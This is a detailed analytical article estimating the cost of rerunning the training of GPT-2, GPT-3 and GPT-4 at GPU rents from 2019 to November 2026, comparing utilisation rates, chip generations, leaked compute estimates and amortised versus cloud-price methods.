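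The January model scored 0.2585 on CORE, about 0.002 above the target. The 4 March model scored 0.2571, just 0.0006 above it. According to the documentation on Mintlify, CORE can be noisy, so a margin that small could be luck. The 14 March model scored 0.2626, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

A bigger worry is that two models with the same CORE score can differ on anything the 22 tests don't cover, such as writing a long story. Developers can also choose training text that is unusually helpful for these tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 before CORE existed, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. If some of the later progress is specific to CORE, $73 understates the cost of a model as good as GPT-2 in every way.

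Karpathy introduced this target after his 2024 run. The $672 model may have been somewhat better or worse than the $73 one by that measure, so the 9.2-fold difference in cost is between models of only roughly equal quality.

### An earlier case: DAWNBench

Costs have fallen this quickly before. DAWNBench was a contest to train an image classifier as cheaply as possible until its five best guesses included the right label for about 93% of images. The organisers' first attempt cost $2,323. Less than a year after the contest was announced, the best entry cost $12.60, or 184 times less (Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*).

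They give four causes for falls of this kind:

- Better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same accuracy.
- Newer chips do more FLOP per second.
- Cloud providers charge less, because they modernise and compete.
- Programmers learn to keep the chips busier.

Hernandez and Brown separately found that the FLOP needed for this accuracy had fallen by a factor of 10. Even if the contestants benefited from that full reduction, the other three causes must have contributed a factor of about 18. All four causes matter over the whole period since 2019, but in the GPT-2 runs since 2024 the chip has stayed the same and its rent has changed little, so almost all of the fall in cost has come from the first cause and perhaps the last.

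### How much of the fall since 2019 is cheaper computation

OpenAI used 128 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or 21,504 chip-hours. According to SiliconANGLE, 1,024 of these chips have a combined peak of 107.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is 105 trillion FLOP per second each. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

An H100's peak is 9.4 times as high as a TPU v3's, so the same computation takes 2,280 H100-hours if utilisation is also 40%. At $3.00 an hour, that cost about $6,850 in January 2026, a sixth of the original $43,000. The fall was entirely due to newer chips, because the hourly rent per chip rose from $2.00 for a TPU v3 to $3.00 for an H100.

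However, 40% may be too high for a run in 2019. Hugging Face says GPT-2's training text was 40 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 10 billion tokens, and one pass through them takes 9 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI would have gone through the text 36 times, which seems like a lot because a model learns less from text it has already seen many times. At 10%, it would have gone through the text nine times. The chips may also have been idle for part of the week while the developers dealt with failures.

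The table shows how much this matters. The last column is the part of Karpathy's 600-fold fall that cheaper computation cannot explain.

| Utilisation in 2019 | OpenAI's compute (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40% | Rerun cost, January 2026 | Fall since 2019 | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 × 10^20 | 571 | $1,710 | 25 | 23 |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1,140 | $3,420 | 13 | 47 |
| 40% | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2,280 | $6,850 | 6.3 | 94 |

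A fall by a factor of 6 to 25 over seven years works out to a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, compared with Karpathy's 2.5. The upper end assumes that utilisation rose from 10% to 40%, so it includes a gain from keeping chips busier. Without better evidence about the original run, a figure near the middle of the range seems only slightly more likely than one near either end.

The fall in cost is almost the same whether one compares spot prices or on-demand prices, as long as the same type is used for both dates. Grover's developers paid 30% of Google's posted rate, presumably for machines that Google could take back at short notice. For the two-hour run, *nanochat* gives a cost of about $15 on the spot market, which is 31% of the $48 on-demand cost. Comparing Grover's rate with today's on-demand price would make the fall look only a third as large.

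### At November 2026 rents

At the median on-demand rent for November, a repeat of the January run would have cost $97 instead of $73. On-demand rent is the natural price to use because the run takes only three hours, too short to justify a one-year contract. A careful buyer could have paid $67 at the mid-October average of $2.74 for completed neocloud rentals. At Nebius's posted price of $4.50, the run would have cost $109.

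Matching GPT-2 with the March code would have cost $53 at the November median rent. This was less than in January, because the GPU-hours needed had fallen by 46% while the rent per GPU-hour had risen by a third. The cost of repeating OpenAI's original computation rose over the same period, from $1,710–6,850 to $2,270–9,090, depending on its utilisation in 2019.

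## GPT-3: one published compute figure, six years of prices

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, a year after GPT-2. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the compute used to train it, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so the cost of a rerun depends mainly on the chip, its utilisation and its rent. GPT-2's compute has to be guessed from the rented hardware, and the guesses differ by a factor of four.

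At 40% utilisation, renting this much compute cost about $375,000 at H100 contract prices in October 2025, when they were lowest, and about $880,000 at the median on-demand price in November 2026. Two groups that trained models of the same size needed about 1.3 and 2 times the GPU-hours calculated at 40% utilisation, so a real training run would probably cost more.

The published figure comes from an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI calculated it using the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens in a passage with one another. Attention typically takes less than 10% of the compute in models like GPT-3, so the true total could be up to about a tenth higher.

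### Lambda's $4.6 million

Soon after the paper came out, Lambda published an estimate of what the run would cost on rented V100s. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculates it as follows:

1. At 28 trillion FLOP per second, one V100 would need 1.12 × 10^10 seconds to perform 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.
2. That is about 355 years, or 3.11 million hours.
3. At $1.50 an hour, 3.11 million hours cost $4.66 million, which Li gives as $4.6 million.

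The 355 years are the total V100 computing time, to be divided among thousands of chips. A single V100 could not have trained GPT-3, because the model's parameters take up 700 gigabytes in 32-bit format and the largest GPU memory at the time was 48 gigabytes.

Li also mistakenly writes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 499 billion tokens, which is the size of the whole dataset. The run used only 300 billion. The mistake doesn't affect his estimate because he started from the published FLOP count. Using 499 billion tokens in the rule would give 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is two-thirds too high.

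Li's speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second is far below the V100's peak for 16-bit training, which is 125 trillion in the chip's fastest common version. Li started from the 14 trillion that the chip's general-purpose circuits can do with 32-bit numbers and doubled it for 16-bit numbers. The higher peak comes from Tensor Cores, separate circuits built for the multiplications that dominate training. Li gave their peak as 112 trillion but did not expect programs to get close to it. In his experience, moving from 32-bit to mostly 16-bit arithmetic usually made image models less than twice as fast, and language models at most four times as fast.

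So Li's 28 trillion FLOP per second is nominally a peak, but it works as an estimate of the Tensor Cores' real speed, equivalent to 22% utilisation. It was close to the 24.6 trillion, or 20% of the peak, that OpenAI later measured on each V100, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). At the measured speed, the run takes 3.55 million GPU-hours, or 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, and would have cost $5.3 million at Lambda's price.

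The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about a tool for predicting the energy use of training, uses the same number of FLOP but assumes that each V100 runs at 130 trillion FLOP per second, the peak of yet another version of the chip. At that speed, training would take about 310 GPUs running for 90 days, or 670,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost $1.0 million, less than a fifth of the cost at the measured speed.

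The 40% utilization assumed for every date, which keeps the costs comparable, is also too high for 2020. It gives 1.74 million V100-hours and a cost of $2.6 million, about half the figures calculated from OpenAI's measured speed.

Li describes the $1.50 in his main text as the lowest three-year reserved price he could find, and in a footnote as the price of a Lambda GPU instance. A three-year reservation would have suited a customer who trained on about 120 V100s for the whole term, which adds up to 355 GPU-years. A customer who wanted 10,000 V100s for two weeks would have needed another use for them afterwards, or a provider willing to rent them for a short time at the same rate. If $1.50 was a reserved price, Li's $4.6 million was therefore too low for a one-off run.

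### The same compute at later prices

At 40% utilisation, GPT-3's compute takes 699,000 A100-hours, 220,000 H100-hours or 96,900 B200-hours. The table multiplies these by the rents for each chip.

| Date | Chip | Type of price | Per GPU-hour | Cost of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | Lambda's rate | $1.50 | $2,620,000 |
| April 2023 | A100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $2.21 | $1,540,000 |
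| April 2023 | H100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $4.76 | $1,050,000 |
| First half of 2023 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $3.05 | $672,000 |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $1.70 | $375,000 |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $2.35 | $518,000 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $2.31 | $224,000 |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $4.95 | $480,000 |
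| 7 September 2026 | H100 | Ornn index | $3.28 | $723,000 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $6.75 | $654,000 |
| October 2026 | H100 | On-demand, Nebius | $4.50 | $992,000 |
| October 2026 | B200 | On-demand, Nebius | $8.50 | $824,000 |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $604,000 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | Advertised on-demand, median | $3.53 | $778,000 |
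| 20 October 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $8.77 | $850,000 |
| November 2026 | H100 | On-demand, median | $3.98 | $878,000 |
| November 2026 | V100 | On-demand | $0.99–1.46 | $1,730,000–2,550,000 |

On one-year H100 contracts, the cost of rerunning GPT-3's training fell by $297,000 between early 2023 and October 2025. By March 2026, it had risen again by about half that amount. On-demand prices have fallen less overall. At CoreWeave's posted rate in April 2023, as reported by TechPowerUp, the rerun would have cost $1.05 million. At the median on-demand rate in November 2026, it would have cost 16% less.

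For someone who wants to do only this run, the on-demand prices are the better guide. A cluster of 1,024 H100s would finish it in nine days at 40% utilisation, but renting that cluster for a year at the October 2025 contract price would have cost over $15 million. The $375,000 is the run's share of such a contract, so it applies to a company that already rents the chips and can keep them in use for the rest of the year.

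Probably nobody could have rented the compute for $224,000, the early March 2026 price, because the run would have needed 1,000 B200s for four days during the shortage.

### What changing chips saved

Six years of price changes would have saved little for someone who still used V100s. At Li's speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second, the rerun would cost $3.1 million to $4.5 million at the listed V100 prices of November 2026, compared with his $4.66 million in 2020. At OpenAI's measured speed, it would cost $3.5 million to $5.2 million, compared with $5.3 million. The V100 costs in the table are lower only because the table assumes 40% utilisation.

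Switching to the H100 saved much more, even though it costs more to rent. At equal utilisation, the run cost a third as much at the median H100 rate in November 2026 as at Lambda's 2020 rate. If utilisation also rose from OpenAI's 20% to 40%, the cost fell by a factor of 6, from $5.3 million to $878,000.

Better software accounts for some of the rise in utilisation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a set of tools for splitting a large model across many GPUs. One technique combines several small operations into one, so the chip moves less data to and from memory. In a test on a model of GPT-3's size, it raised the speed of each A100 by 19%. OpenAI didn't have this version of the software in 2020, but someone repeating the run today would have it or something better.

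### Two real runs at this size

Whether 40% utilisation is realistic depends on how well a large cluster works over weeks or months. Meta came close to repeating GPT-3's run with OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters. It largely copied GPT-3's settings and planned to train on 300 billion tokens (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). The usual rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's total. At 40% utilisation, that would take 701,000 A100-hours.

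Meta needed about twice as many GPU-hours. Its run used 992 A100s from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the project. That is 63 calendar days, although Zhang has put the training time at 56 days. Renting 992 GPUs for 56 to 63 days means paying for 1.33 million to 1.50 million GPU-hours. Utilisation over the whole period was only 19–21%.

One reason was hardware failures, which caused at least 35 manual restarts and led the team to swap out more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts as well. For each manual restart, the team paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The model's errors also sometimes shot up during training. The team then had to go back to an earlier copy, losing the work done since, and make smaller adjustments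 to the parameters at each step.

Each interruption leaves the whole cluster idle. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Linden Li cite an entry in Meta's logs about a wait of around 30 minutes for a program to return to its place in the training data. With 1,024 GPUs waiting, that wasted 512 GPU-hours, or about $1,100 at CoreWeave's 2023 rate for an A100. If all 105 or so restarts had involved such a wait, the waits would have taken only about 4% of the GPU-hours. Most of the lost time must have gone on other things, such as finding faults and repeating lost work.

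The chips also did less useful work than their reported speed suggests. Zhang and colleagues report up to 147 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 47% of the A100's peak, but this probably includes recomputation. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chip then performs about eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, and the model learns nothing more from the extra two. *OPT 175B* gives the run's total as 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 37% more than the six-FLOP rule gives and close to what recomputation would produce. Without recomputation, the top speed would be about 110 trillion FLOP per second, or 35% utilisation. Interruptions and slower periods reduced this to around 20%.

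BigScience, an open research collaboration, had less trouble training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It trained the model on 366 billion tokens in many languages, which comes to 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP. The run took about three and a half months on 384 A100s and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, according to *BLOOM* (2022). That is 26% more than the 861,000 GPU-hours it would have taken at 40% utilisation, and implies utilisation of 32%.

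That total probably includes spare GPUs. BigScience kept 32 in reserve in case others failed, which makes 416 altogether. The reported hours would last 108 days, or about three and a half months, on 416 GPUs and nearly four months on 384. A customer would have to rent the spares too, so the higher total is the right one for estimating costs.

The spares were useful, because one or two GPUs failed in a typical week. Backup machines took over automatically, and the program saved a copy of the model every three hours, so a failure caused only a short delay. A software bug and a lack of disk space stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours at a time. The model's errors spiked only once, and it soon recovered.

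BLOOM's budget was in GPU-hours because BigScience used a supercomputer funded by the French government. The title of its design paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), gives the budget's approximate size. The final run used 8% more than a million GPU-hours. Most of the excess probably came from a late decision to train on 25 billion more tokens, after new research suggested that large models benefit from more data. At CoreWeave's 2023 rate, BLOOM's GPU-hours would have cost $2.4 million.

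The design paper also warns that researchers estimate a chip's speed in FLOP in widely different ways. It is therefore better to work from GPU-hours and tokens where possible, as the table below does for OPT-175B and BLOOM. The table's other two rows come from speed tests of models about the size of GPT-3. The Megatron-LM developers estimated that 1,024 A100s would take 34 days to train one, at a speed that includes recomputation. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper about training on more than 10,000 GPUs, reports 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs, apparently A100s.

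| Run or test | GPUs | A100-hours | A100-hours at 40% | Actual utilisation | Cost at $2.21 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 1,330,000–1,500,000 | 701,000 | 19–21% | $2.9–3.3 million |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1,083,000 | 861,000 | 32% | $2.4 million |
| Megatron-LM estimate | 1,024 | 836,000 | 701,000 | 34% | $1.8 million |
| MegaScale test | 12,288 | 508,000 | 701,000 | 55% | $1.1 million |

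The two tests probably overstate what a customer would achieve, because they don't include the breakdowns that happen over weeks of training. But software has improved since Meta's and BigScience's runs. In *MegaScale*'s tests, a later version of Megatron-LM reached about 41% on the same 12,288 GPUs. So 40% seems reasonable for an experienced team with good current software, but optimistic for a team's first run of this size.

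If these utilisation rates carry over to the H100, the November 2026 rerun would cost about $640,000 at MegaScale's rate, $1.1 million at BLOOM's and $1.7–1.9 million at OPT-175B's. So a team's skill matters about as much as the difference between the cheapest and most expensive H100 rents in the table for 2026.

Both projects also used compute outside the final run. BigScience attributes about 37% of BLOOM's total computing emissions to the final training run and the rest to earlier runs, evaluation and other work. If emissions are roughly proportional to compute, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much compute as the final run. Zhang and colleagues put the figure for OPT-175B at about two times, including downtime. Cottier and colleagues found a range of 1.2 to 4 times for whole projects, but they based it partly on these two models, so it doesn't independently support either figure.

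### GPT-3 quality from less compute

Training with as much compute as GPT-3 used does not guarantee an equally good model. When Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B without worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. OPT-175B was trained on different data, so its training did not exactly repeat GPT-3's.

In 2022, Venigalla and Li of MosaicML, which sold tools and computing for training models, announced that its customers could train a model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000. The model would have 30 billion parameters instead of GPT-3's 175 billion, but would train on 610 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take 1.10 × 10^23 FLOP, 65% less than GPT-3.

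The proposal was based on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens. Researchers had used it to show that large models such as GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. The formula predicts an error of 2.078 for GPT-3 and 2.071 for MosaicML's smaller model.

The $450,000 is therefore a fixed-capability cost. Repeating GPT-3's own 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP at the same price per FLOP would have cost about $1.3 million. In a MosaicML poll on Twitter and LinkedIn, around 60% of respondents guessed that a GPT-3-quality model would cost more than $1 million. Venigalla and Li present this as a misconception, but the guess would have been right for GPT-3's original training recipe.

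MosaicML made the offer before it had finished training the model. It calculated the cost from the training speed it had measured on 256 A100s, and it predicted the quality. Two models with the same predicted error can also differ in how well they do particular tasks. In June 2023, the company released a 30-billion-parameter model, MPT-30B, and claimed that it was better than the original GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023). This claim makes the 2022 prediction more credible, but it is the company's own and doesn't show that 610 billion tokens would have been enough.

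If the prediction was right, MosaicML's recipe would take 77,100 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That would have cost $131,000 at the October 2025 contract price and $307,000 at the November 2026 on-demand median. Rents rose over that year, but the November 2026 cost would still be below $375,000, the lowest cost of renting GPT-3's original compute.

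## GPT-4: a cost built on estimated compute

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published how much compute it used to train the model. Outsiders estimate about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 67 times GPT-3's total. At 40% utilisation, renting that much compute cost about $25 million at H100 contract prices in October 2025, when those prices were lowest, and about $59 million at the median on-demand price in November 2026.

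These figures are less certain than GPT-3's because the compute estimate depends on leaked details of OpenAI's hardware. Published costs for the original run range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they measure different things.

### How outsiders estimated the compute

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. One chart plots the model's error against compute, but on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. Anyone who knew the compute of one of the smaller models on the chart could work out GPT-4's, but OpenAI didn't publish the smaller models' compute either.

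SemiAnalysis published the most detailed outside account four months after GPT-4's release. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) say only that they gathered their information "from many sources". The details were for paying subscribers but soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

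*GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial copy of the figures, says that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. That total is consistent with the other figures, since 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 34% of their peak, the middle of both ranges, would perform 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP.

Counting operations gives a similar total. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, or parts of the network, with 111 billion parameters each. Each token passes through two experts, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the two experts alone account for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 2.15 × 10^25, each token would also have to use about 54 billion parameters outside the experts, for example in attention. That is plausible,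 though it's a little more than the rounded parameter counts allow.

If every token had used all 1.8 trillion parameters, training would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times as much. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that even a 1-trillion-parameter model that worked this way would cost about $300 million to train.

Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, also from the hardware and the length of the run. The two estimates seem to agree because they share a source, so this is probably not independent evidence. Epoch AI says it relied on second-hand reports for both inputs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) derives 57 million A100-hours from Epoch AI's data, which is exactly what 25,000 chips use in 95 days.

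Inflection, another AI developer, said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2. If the newer and better model took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI estimated. However, Inflection may have had no better information about GPT-4 than anyone else.

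### How wide the range is

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, the category with a 90% confidence range of a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which seems much too wide for this model. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would need over six years to reach the top of the range, but OpenAI finished training in August 2022, 27 months after NVIDIA launched the chip. The bottom of the range is just twice GPT-3's compute, although Patel and Wong say OpenAI was aiming for 100 times as much.

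The Decoder reports a narrower range from Epoch AI, 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range doesn't fit the leaked details, because 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 95 days would perform only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the leaked cluster size and duration are right, only utilisation remains uncertain. The total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation, roughly what Meta got from its OPT-175B run, and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%, the top of Epoch AI's typical range. So the main risk to the estimate is that the leak was wrong.

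### SemiAnalysis' two prices from 2023

SemiAnalysis estimated that the original run would have cost about $63 million in the cloud, at about $1 per A100-hour. It estimated that a rerun in July 2023 would have cost $21.5 million, using about 8,192 H100s for 55 days at $2 per H100-hour.

The $63 million figure is slightly higher than its inputs imply. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million GPU-hours, so either the average price must have been a little over $1 per GPU-hour or the run must have lasted a little longer than 100 days.

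The $21.5 million matches its inputs, since 8,192 chips running for 55 days use 10.8 million GPU-hours. But the H100s would have to run at 56% of their dense 16-bit peak to perform 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. That is far above the 32–36% that SemiAnalysis reported for the original run. SemiAnalysis called that rate extremely low and blamed it partly on the many failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies.

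Utilisation of 56% is possible but optimistic. MegaScale's developers reached 55% on more than 12,000 GPUs, but in a speed test rather than a run lasting months. A more typical case is Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model trained on a Swiss public supercomputer. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in around 6 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's Grace-Hopper modules. If each module has the same peak speed as an H100, utilisation was about 32%. The reported hours leave out failures and downtime.

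Going from about 57 million A100-hours to 10.8 million H100-hours also implies that each H100 is 5.3 times as fast as an A100, above the factor of 2.2 to 3.3 that MosaicML had measured a few months earlier. SemiAnalysis may have assumed training in 8-bit arithmetic, in which case the H100s would need only 28% utilisation. But few teams had trained a model this large in 8-bit by then.

The $2 rent was even harder to get than the speed. CoreWeave charged $4.76 in April 2023, one-year contracts cost about $3.05, and the multi-year contracts that Cheah described cost $4 or more. Contract prices didn't fall to about $2 until late 2024.

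Private deals could have been cheaper. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be substantially lower than the public ones. But a customer asking for 8,192 of the scarcest chips on the market probably had little bargaining power. A rent of $2 an hour was also close to Cheah's later estimate of a provider's own costs, $1.65 an hour, so it looks more like the cost to a company that owned its H100s than the price for an outsider.

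The table shows what SemiAnalysis' rerun would have cost with other assumptions.

| Utilisation | Million H100-hours | At $2.00 | At $3.05 (contract midpoint) | At $4.76 (CoreWeave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 10.8 | $22 million | $33 million | $51 million |
| 40% | 15.1 | $30 million | $46 million | $72 million |
| 32% | 18.9 | $38 million | $58 million | $90 million |

At average utilisation and the going contract rate, the cost comes to $46 million, about twice the published figure. But $2 per H100-hour was a reasonable forecast of the rent. For OpenAI's runs in 2024, Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3 and describes about $2 as the general trend.

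### Why one run has several costs

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware value and energy, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Their estimate based on cloud prices, published in 2024 in Stanford University's annual AI Index report, was about $78 million for the run.

Cottier and colleagues based their cloud price on past rents from Microsoft's cloud where possible. They normally use the three-year commitment price because they think it is closest to what large developers pay, even for shorter rentals. Spread over 57 million A100-hours, their $78 million estimate works out to $1.37 an hour. SemiAnalysis got a lower total mainly because it assumed about $1 an hour. At the $2.21 an hour CoreWeave posted in April 2023, the same hours would have cost $126 million.

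The amortised cost depends on how quickly the owner's hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues assume that value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, in line with past improvements in computing speed per dollar. They use two formulas:

value at start = purchase price per chip / e^(0.322 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

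The 0.322 is the same rate of decline converted for use with e (0.14 × ln 10), and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Their published inputs roughly reproduce the GPT-4 figure:

1. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip. For 25,000 chips, that is $766 million, close to the $800 million estimate.
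2. Training began around May 2022, about 1.75 years after the date from which Cottier and colleagues start counting. By then, each chip with its share of the equipment was worth about $17,400.
3. The run used 57 million chip-hours, or 6,510 chip-years. Multiplying $17,400 by 6,510 and by 0.322 gives $36.5 million.

Energy would make up the remaining $3 million to $4 million, or about 9% of the total, which matches its average share in their estimates.

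The amortised cost is much lower than the purchase price because the chips were already 21 months old and the run used them for only three more months, which used up about 8% of their remaining value. If OpenAI had done the same run when the A100 was new, the hardware cost would have been $64 million.

The formula charges the run only for the hours it used, which assumes the owner has other work for the chips before and after. It also assumes that chips lose value steadily. In 2026, however, rents for older chips rose, so an owner's H100s may have lost little value or even gained some. Cottier and colleagues tested other rates of decline and found that their estimates changed by 10–30% on average. Their estimates also leave out data centre buildings, maintenance and loan interest, all of which a cloud provider has to recover through its rents.

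A cloud price already covers networking, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their paper. Cloud prices tend to overstate what developers spend when they own their chips, but OpenAI is a borderline case. It relied on Microsoft's data centres and, according to Epoch AI, still owned no significant amount of compute in 2024. What OpenAI actually paid for GPT-4 therefore depended on its private terms with Microsoft.

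Cottier and colleagues checked both methods against two models whose costs were partly public:

| Model | Cost based on public information | Cloud-price estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |

The cloud method underestimated the cost of OPT-175B and overestimated that of BLOOM, while the amortised method underestimated both. Two cases are too few to show which method is better. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortised estimates, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. Their range for the cost of buying the hardware is narrower, from half to twice the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion.

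None of these figures includes experiments or staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). He may have meant the whole project. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's development, including experiments, cost $90 million. Across the four models they studied closely, hardware made up 47–64% of total development costs, which also included staff and energy. If GPT-4 was in that range, its development cost $140 million to $190 million, which fits Altman's statement.

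For a company that already has a suitable cluster and keeps it busy, the relevant cost is $40 million. A newcomer who wanted to own the hardware would have needed about $800 million before training could start. For someone who wants the compute only once, the relevant cost is the rent, and it's the one that changes with the market.

### The same compute at later prices

At 40% utilisation, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes 46.7 million A100-hours, 14.7 million H100-hours or 6.5 million B200-hours. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses the same 40% to estimate how large a cluster the biggest training runs needed. The table prices these hours with rents from the same sources as before and includes the low and high ends of the narrower range reported for Epoch AI.

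| Date | Chip | Type of price | Per GPU-hour | Cost if 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Cost if 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Cost if 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $2.21 | $49 million | $103 million | $492 million |
| April 2023 | H100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $4.76 | $33 million | $70 million | $334 million |
| First half of 2023 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $3.05 | $21 million | $45 million | $214 million |
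| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $1.70 | $12 million | $25 million | $119 million |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | $2.35 | $17 million | $35 million | $165 million |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | Ornn index | $3.28 | $23 million | $48 million | $230 million |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $6.75 | $21 million | $44 million | $208 million |
| October 2026 | B200 | On-demand, Nebius | $8.50 | $26 million | $55 million | $262 million |
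| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $19 million | $40 million | $192 million |
| November 2026 | H100 | On-demand, median | $3.98 | $28 million | $59 million | $279 million |

On one-year H100 contracts, the central estimate of GPT-4's compute cost fell by $20 million between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by nearly $10 million in five months. The percentage changes don't depend on how much compute GPT-4 actually used, so the trend is much better established than the cost at any one date.

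The highest H100 rent in the table is 2.8 times the lowest, while the high compute estimate is ten times the low one. The narrower compute range that the leaked cluster allows, 1.3 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, spans a factor of 2.5, similar to the spread in rents.

An actual run might well need more GPU-hours than the table assumes. The developers of Apertus think 4,096 GPUs could realistically repeat their run in about 90 days, allowing for interruptions. At that pace, the same cluster would need about 280 days, or 27.6 million GPU-hours, to match GPT-4's compute. That would cost $65 million at the March 2026 contract price and $110 million at the November on-demand median, each almost twice the corresponding figure in the table.

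In March 2024, NVIDIA said that training a mixture-of-experts model of this size, with 1.8 trillion parameters, would take 90 days on either 8,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) or 2,000 Blackwell GPUs. If the model needed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the Hopper GPUs would run at an average of 34% of the H100's 16-bit peak. That is realistic and close to the utilization in SemiAnalysis' account of the original run.

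The Blackwell figure implies utilisation of 60% of the B200's 16-bit peak. NVIDIA claimed a fourfold gain per chip, although the B200's 16-bit peak is only 2.3 times that of the Hopper chip. It presumably counted on lower-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips. At the rents of 7 September 2026, NVIDIA's figures put the cost at $57 million on Hopper and $29 million on Blackwell, a saving of about half. At equal utilisation, the saving was only about 10%. NVIDIA was promoting a chip that customers couldn't yet use, so its claim is better treated as a best case.

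### Renting thousands of linked GPUs

The calculation assumes that a customer can rent any number of GPUs at the quoted price. Rerunning GPT-2's training would take one machine an afternoon, while rerunning GPT-4's would take 8,192 H100s working together for 75 days at 40% utilisation.

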